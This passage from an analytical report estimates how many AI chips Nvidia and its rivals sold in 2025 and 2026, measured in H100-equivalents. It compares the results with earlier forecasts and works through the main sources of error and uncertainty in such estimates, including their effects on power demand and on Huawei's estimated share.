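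3. *Count the Blackwells.* About $37 billion of the Rubin revenue is for compute, which leaves $245 billion for older chips. Treating them all as Blackwells at $43,000 to $50,000 each gives 4.9 million to 5.7 million packages, or 12.4 million to 14.4 million H100-equivalents.

4. *Scale up to the world.* Nvidia's total is 5.6 million to 6.7 million packages, or 18 million to 23 million H100-equivalents. Dividing by a Nvidia share of 60% gives 31 million to 38 million for the world.

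The middle of that range is also 34 million. The match is only weak support for either estimate, because Epoch AI's growth rate is based on the same revenue and similar prices. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of 65%, the range would be 28 million to 35 million.

The assumption about current Rubin sales has a fairly small effect on the estimate. If Nvidia sells $80 billion of Rubin systems this quarter instead of $40 billion, its total rises by about 3 million H100-equivalents. Comparing chips at 16-bit precision has an effect of similar size. A Rubin then counts as only four H100s, so the world total falls from 34 million to about 30 million.

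Spending by cloud companies suggests a slightly lower number. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the largest of them were increasing capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth and a 2026 total of 30 million. The same method would have given too low an estimate for 2025, though, because additions grew 2.7-fold that year on a similar rise in spending.

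A total of 34 million leaves nearly 14 million for Nvidia's rivals, almost three times their 2025 sales. The rapid growth in Google's production makes this easier to believe. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect Broadcom to use 290,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. At 37 H100-equivalents per wafer of TPU v7s, those wafers could provide up to 10.7 million H100-equivalents, though some are for Broadcom's other customers and some of the chips will not be sold until 2027. Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the smaller designers would still need to supply perhaps 4 million or 5 million, compared with 2 million from the first three in 2025.

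By this estimate, designers will have sold a total of about 54 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 2.7 times the total a year earlier. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found similar, 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

### How did the forecasts fare?

Forecasters have tended to predict too many Nvidia chips and to expect new generations too early. The outcomes in the table are estimates, and those for 2026 come from the calculation above.

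| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal online forecast: Nvidia chips in 2025 | Late 2024 | 6.5–7 million | 4.6–5.1 million sold; about 6 million packaged |
| AI 2027: world stock at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 22.5 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| JP Morgan: Blackwells in 2025 | 2025 | 5.2 million | 3.2–3.7 million sold; about 4 million packaged |
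| JP Morgan: Blackwells in 2026 | 2025 | 1.8 million | 4.9–5.7 million |
| JP Morgan: Rubins in 2026 | 2025 | 5.7 million | 0.7–0.95 million |
| Huang: Blackwells and Rubins in 2025 and 2026 | October 2025 | 10 million packages | 8.8–10.4 million |

The late-2024 forecast was for about two million Hoppers and five million Blackwells, based on the packaging process each generation uses. It assumed data-centre revenue of $177 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia took in more, $193.7 billion, but sold about a third fewer chips than forecast. Data-centre revenue per chip was about $43,000, compared with the $26,000 the forecast implied. The forecast was only 8 to 17% higher than the number of chips packaged.

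JP Morgan's forecast became public through a post on X, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025) repeated. The forecast of 5.2 million Blackwells for 2025 was too high even as a count of chips packaged. For 2026, the bank forecast 1.8 million Blackwells and 5.7 million Rubins, or 7.5 million in total, yet TweakTown reported that it expected no growth in Nvidia's AI GPU shipments that year. These forecasts are consistent if the bank also expected about two million Hoppers in 2025.

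The bank's total of 7.5 million chips for 2026 may be only 12 to 34% too high, but its mix of chips was badly wrong because Rubin arrived late in the year. At current specifications, that mix would provide 55 million H100-equivalents, well over twice Nvidia's likely output. Morgan Stanley's wafer figures from May 2026 have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their 2.1 million Rubins would bring Nvidia alone to 34 million H100-equivalents.

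AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, did better, though partly by luck. It put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 and expected it to multiply by 2.25 each year, reaching 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's data give a stock of only 6.7 million at the start of 2025, which then tripled, so the forecast's high starting point and low growth rate nearly cancelled out.

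AI 2027 split its growth rate into a 1.35-fold yearly gain from more efficient chips and a 1.65-fold yearly gain from making more of them. We can compare these figures with Nvidia's sales by counting dies, since each Blackwell chip has two. Nvidia sold about 1.9 times as many dies in 2025 as in 2024, and the average die was about 1.4 times as fast. AI 2027 was therefore nearly right about efficiency but underestimated how quickly production would grow.

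Huang's forecast has been the most accurate so far, but he had the advantage of seeing Nvidia's orders and its suppliers' commitments. His figure of 10 million packages combines two generations, so the total stayed accurate despite the delay to Rubin.

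## Which uncertainties dominate the estimate?

The largest possible errors in Shiller's estimate come from definitions, such as counting dies as chips. A forecaster can remove these errors by checking what each number covers. The main remaining unknowns are how many Blackwells Nvidia sold and how much computing power its rivals added. They make the 2025 world total of about six million Blackwell-equivalents uncertain by 13 to 20% either way.

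### Correcting one input at a time

The formula for world production is N = S / (b × m), where S is Blackwell sales, b is Blackwell's share of Nvidia's output and m is Nvidia's share of world output. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| Correction | S | b | m | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shiller's inputs) | 3.5 million | 75% | 80% | 5.8 million |
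| Count packages instead of dies | 1.8 million | 75% | 80% | 3.0 million |
| Include all buyers outside China | 3.0 million | 75% | 80% | 5.0 million |
| Scale three and a half quarters up to a year | 3.43 million | 75% | 80% | 5.7 million |
| Use Nvidia's share of computing power | 3.43 million | 75% | 65% | 7.0 million |
| Use Blackwell's share of computing power | 3.43 million | 90% | 65% | 5.9 million |

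The fully corrected total is within 1% of the uncorrected one, but the intermediate totals, with only some corrections applied, range from 3.0 million to 7.0 million. Correcting only for the fact that Huang was counting dies would have roughly halved a nearly correct estimate.

Mixing years has a similar effect. Dividing the three million packages shipped by October 2025 by a 60% share for Nvidia and a 75% share for Blackwell gives 6.7 million. But the shipments are from 2025, while 60% is a plausible Nvidia share for 2026, when Google was buying far more TPUs.

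### Why the errors cancelled

Shiller's inputs contain two pairs of errors, and the errors within each pair nearly cancel. Counting dies as chips doubled S, but using orders from only four companies cut it by a factor of 1.9, because those companies had ordered 1.8 million packages while Nvidia was shipping 3.43 million a year to all its customers. In the other pair, a Blackwell share that was too low raised the total by 20%, and an Nvidia share that was too high lowered it by 19%.

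The method does not ensure that these errors cancel, and in 2024 they did not. The same four companies bought 1.3 million Hoppers that year. Dividing that by Shiller's two shares gives a world total of 2.2 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's quarterly table, with the corrected Trainium2 count, gives 5.2 million. A Hopper has only one die, so no double counting made up for the missing customers, and the method gives less than half the correct figure.

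### The inputs ranked by effect

The next table ranks the inputs by how much a plausible error in each would change the estimate. Number precision comes last because it affects only a total in FLOP/s, not the chip count.

| Input | Mistake | Error in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Die or package | Counting each die as a chip | Factor of 2 |
| Buyers | Using four companies' orders as total sales | Factor of 1.9 |
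| Twelve months chosen | Using a year that starts six months too early or late | Factor of 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Nvidia share | 80% instead of 65% | Factor of 1.23 |
| Blackwell share | 75% instead of 90% | Factor of 1.20 |
| Number precision | Using 8-bit speed for a 16-bit total | Factor of 2, or 4 if the 8-bit speed is also sparse |

The factor for missing buyers is hard to work out in advance. Huang said that the five largest hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business, which suggests multiplying their orders by 1.7. Epoch AI estimates that a similar group owns 71% of the world's AI computing power, which would suggest only 1.4, but that share includes chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it shouldn't be used to scale up Nvidia's sales. Both multipliers are below 1.9, partly because the March 2025 slide covered four companies rather than five and left out anything they ordered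 later in the year.

The choice of twelve-month period matters because output is growing so fast. If output grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, moving the period by half a year changes the total by a factor of 1.8, the square root of 3.3. At the newer rate of 2.5-fold a year (You), the factor is 1.6. The quarterly data agree with the newer rate, giving 8.7 million H100-equivalents for the twelve months to June 2025 and 13.7 million, or 1.6 times as many, for the twelve months to December.

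Estimates for a single new chip depend even more on which twelve months are counted. According to the same data, Nvidia sold 2.3 million Blackwells in the twelve months to September 2025 and 3.2 million in calendar year 2025. Moving the period three months later adds about 40%, because it replaces a quarter when Blackwell had barely started shipping with its best quarter up to then.

Nvidia's share has a smaller effect, but it can change so quickly that a figure from even a few quarters earlier may be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Worldwide sales average about 8.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter in 2026. Adding Broadcom's increase of one million to an average quarter, with all other sales unchanged, would cut Nvidia's share from 65% to 58%.

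### Errors of definition and real uncertainty

The questions about dies, buyers, months and precision are about definitions. Each has a known correct answer, and in 2025 most of the answers were in the small print of Nvidia's slides. Treating them as ordinary uncertainty gives poor results. For example, if 3.6 million could mean either dies or packages, the world total is either 3.0 million or 6.0 million, and the average of 4.5 million is wrong in both cases.

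The estimate also depends on how computing power is defined. If the question calls for 8-bit computing power, using the growth rate that Li found for running AI agents will make the estimate wrong by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

More careful reading won't resolve the remaining uncertainties, so the estimate needs ranges for them. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the average price of a Blackwell chip, and nobody outside Google and Broadcom knows exactly how many TPUs Google bought.

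### Combining the remaining errors by hand

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in an input changes the answer by a factor. Logarithms turn those factors into sums:

ln N = ln S − ln b − ln m

If the errors are independent, they will rarely all be in the same direction, so the combined error is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For errors that are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

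The table uses a 90% range for each input in 2025, judged from the evidence for that input. The range for Blackwell sales, for example, runs from a little below the revenue model's 3.2 million to a little above the 3.7 million that Huang's October announcement implies. The half-width is half the logarithm of the ratio of the high end to the low end.

| Input | 90% range | Middle | Half-width | Half-width squared |
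|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwells sold (S) | 3.0–4.0 million | 3.46 million | 0.144 | 0.0207 |
| Blackwell share (b) | 87–93% | 90% | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| Nvidia share (m) | 58–72% | 64.6% | 0.108 | 0.0117 |
| Sum | | | | 0.0335 |

1. *Find the middle.* Dividing 3.46 million by 0.90 × 0.646 gives 6.0 million.

2. *Find the combined half-width.* The square root of 0.0335 is 0.183.

3. *Turn it back into a factor.* The exponential of 0.183 is 1.20, so the range runs from 6.0 million divided by 1.20 to 6.0 million multiplied by 1.20.

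The result is 5.0 million to 7.2 million Blackwell-equivalents. Setting all three inputs to their extreme values at once would give a wider range, 4.5 million to 7.9 million, but this is unlikely if the errors are independent.

The last column shows where more research would help. Uncertainty about Blackwell sales accounts for 62% of the total variance, Nvidia's share for 35% and Blackwell's share for 3%. Knowing Blackwell sales exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the result from a factor of 1.20 to 1.12, while knowing Blackwell's share exactly would leave it at about 1.20.

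For AMD and Google, Epoch AI does this kind of calculation with Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% range. Simulation also works for errors that aren't bell-shaped. For example, Epoch AI treats every price in its range for an AMD chip as equally likely.

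### When the errors are linked

The calculation above assumes independence, but some inputs rely on the same evidence. That can make the true range wider or narrower.

Uncertainty about prices widens the range. Epoch AI's table gives a separate 90% range for each Blackwell model in each quarter. If the errors in these estimates were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total to October 2025 would be 2.54 million packages, with a range of 2.4 million to 2.7 million. But if Epoch AI has overestimated what large customers pay, it has probably done so in every quarter. In that case the low ends should be added together, and so should the high ends, which gives a range of 2.2 million to just under 3.0 million.

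The three million packages Huang announced are far outside the first range and almost exactly at the top of the second. One comparison can't prove that a shared price error caused the mismatch, but it is a good reason to use the second, wider range. It is also why the 90% range for Blackwell sales above is as wide as a single quarter's, although it covers a whole year.

The link between S and m has the opposite effect. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's share from its own chip counts, including its Blackwell count. If Nvidia sold 3.7 million Blackwells instead of 3.2 million, its share of the world total was higher too. Keeping the share fixed in the formula would raise the world total by 16%, as though every rival had also sold 16% more. The true increase is about 10%, because the number of chips rivals sold doesn't change.

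Adding the rivals' output to Nvidia's avoids this problem:

N = S / b + R

R is the computing power of all the other designers' chips, about 1.9 million Blackwell-equivalents in 2025 according to the sales data. A range of 1.5 million to 2.5 million allows for errors in the TPU count and for the smaller designers that Epoch AI leaves out. Nvidia's total is 3.9 million, which is Blackwell sales of 3.5 million divided by Blackwell's share of that total, 0.90. Blackwell sales contribute 0.56 million to the uncertainty in Nvidia's total, and Blackwell's share contributes 0.13 million.

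In a sum, the squares of the errors themselves add up, without logarithms:

√(0.56² + 0.13² + 0.50²) = 0.76

The world total is then 5.9 million, with a range of 5.1 million to 6.7 million. The uncertainty falls from 20% either way to 13%, using nearly the same evidence. Scaling up from Nvidia's market share makes sense when there is no information about its rivals, but a forecaster who has a count for each rival does better to add up the counts.

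### Do the chief uncertainties lie elsewhere?

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* gives five scenarios for the world's computing power, all starting from 1.30 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2025. Readers can use them to test Shiller's remark that the main uncertainties lie outside the chip count.

| Scenario | 2030 (FLOP/s) | 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.03 × 10²³ |
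| Rather conservative | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | 6.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rather optimistic | 7.1 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Highly optimistic | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

For 2050, Shiller is clearly right. The highest scenario is about 30,000 times the lowest, and even neighbouring scenarios differ by a factor of 8 to 19, so a factor of two in the starting figure is small by comparison. In the most optimistic scenario, chips do 512 times as much computation per dollar and yearly production capacity, measured in spending, grows fifty-fold, which makes a 20% error in the number of chips made in 2025 trivial.

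The paper's conclusion about digital minds would also hold if the chip count were off by a factor of two. Shiller's median forecasts for each use add up to 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050. If each needed as much computing power as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and all ran at once, they would use 4% of the total computing power in the moderate scenario. With half the starting chip count they would use 8%, still below Shiller's upper limit of 10%. In the rather conservative scenario they would need 67%, which is over the limit whether or not the chip count is right.

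The remark is less convincing for total computing power in 2030. By then the four scenarios with any growth differ by only a factor of four, and the moderate and rather optimistic ones differ by 15%. A factor-of-two error in the starting figure would be much larger than that 15% gap. In the moderate scenario, such an error would mean reaching a given total in the early 2030s about 17 months earlier or later.

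Growth is still the bigger unknown, even over a few years. Two forecasts that start from the same number but assume 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold annual growth will differ by 20% after eight months and by a factor of two after two and a half years. Shiller's scenarios may also be too narrow for 2030. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 13.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, the chips sold from 2025 to 2030 will provide about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at the H100's 16-bit speed. That is twice Shiller's highly optimistic figure, though the actual 16-bit total would be somewhat lower because Rubin's gains are mostly at lower precision.

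### Where a factor of two matters

The starting figure matters most for questions about the next year or two, before differences in growth have had time to build up.

Multiplying the number of each chip in Epoch AI's table by its rated power gives 5.2 gigawatts of electricity demand for the chips sold in the first nine months of 2025. At the same ratio of power to speed, the whole year's chips would draw 7.7 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's rule, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the year's sales needed about 15 gigawatts of supply.

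If chips sold in 2026 provide 34 million H100-equivalents and are 40% more energy-efficient, the yearly improvement Shiller assumes, their data centres will draw about 27 gigawatts. A grid planner who mistook dies for packages could prepare for 54 gigawatts, twice the supply needed. The opposite mistake would leave half the chips without power. An error of 15% would be about 4 gigawatts, which is still the demand of several large data centres but much easier to plan around.

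Estimates of a country's share of world supply are also sensitive to errors that affect only some producers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia makes 60% of the world's total, Huawei makes 2.4%. Counting Nvidia's dies as packages would double Nvidia's estimated output but not Huawei's, so Huawei would appear to make one-fiftieth as much as Nvidia and 1.5% of the world's total. An error that affected both companies equally, such as assuming that every chip takes too long to install, would not change the ratio between them.

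Huawei's production is more uncertain than the world total. Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, which puts its share of the computing power sold that year between about 1% and 4%. Anyone judging how well export controls are working would therefore learn more from a better count of Huawei's chips than from a better estimate of the world total.
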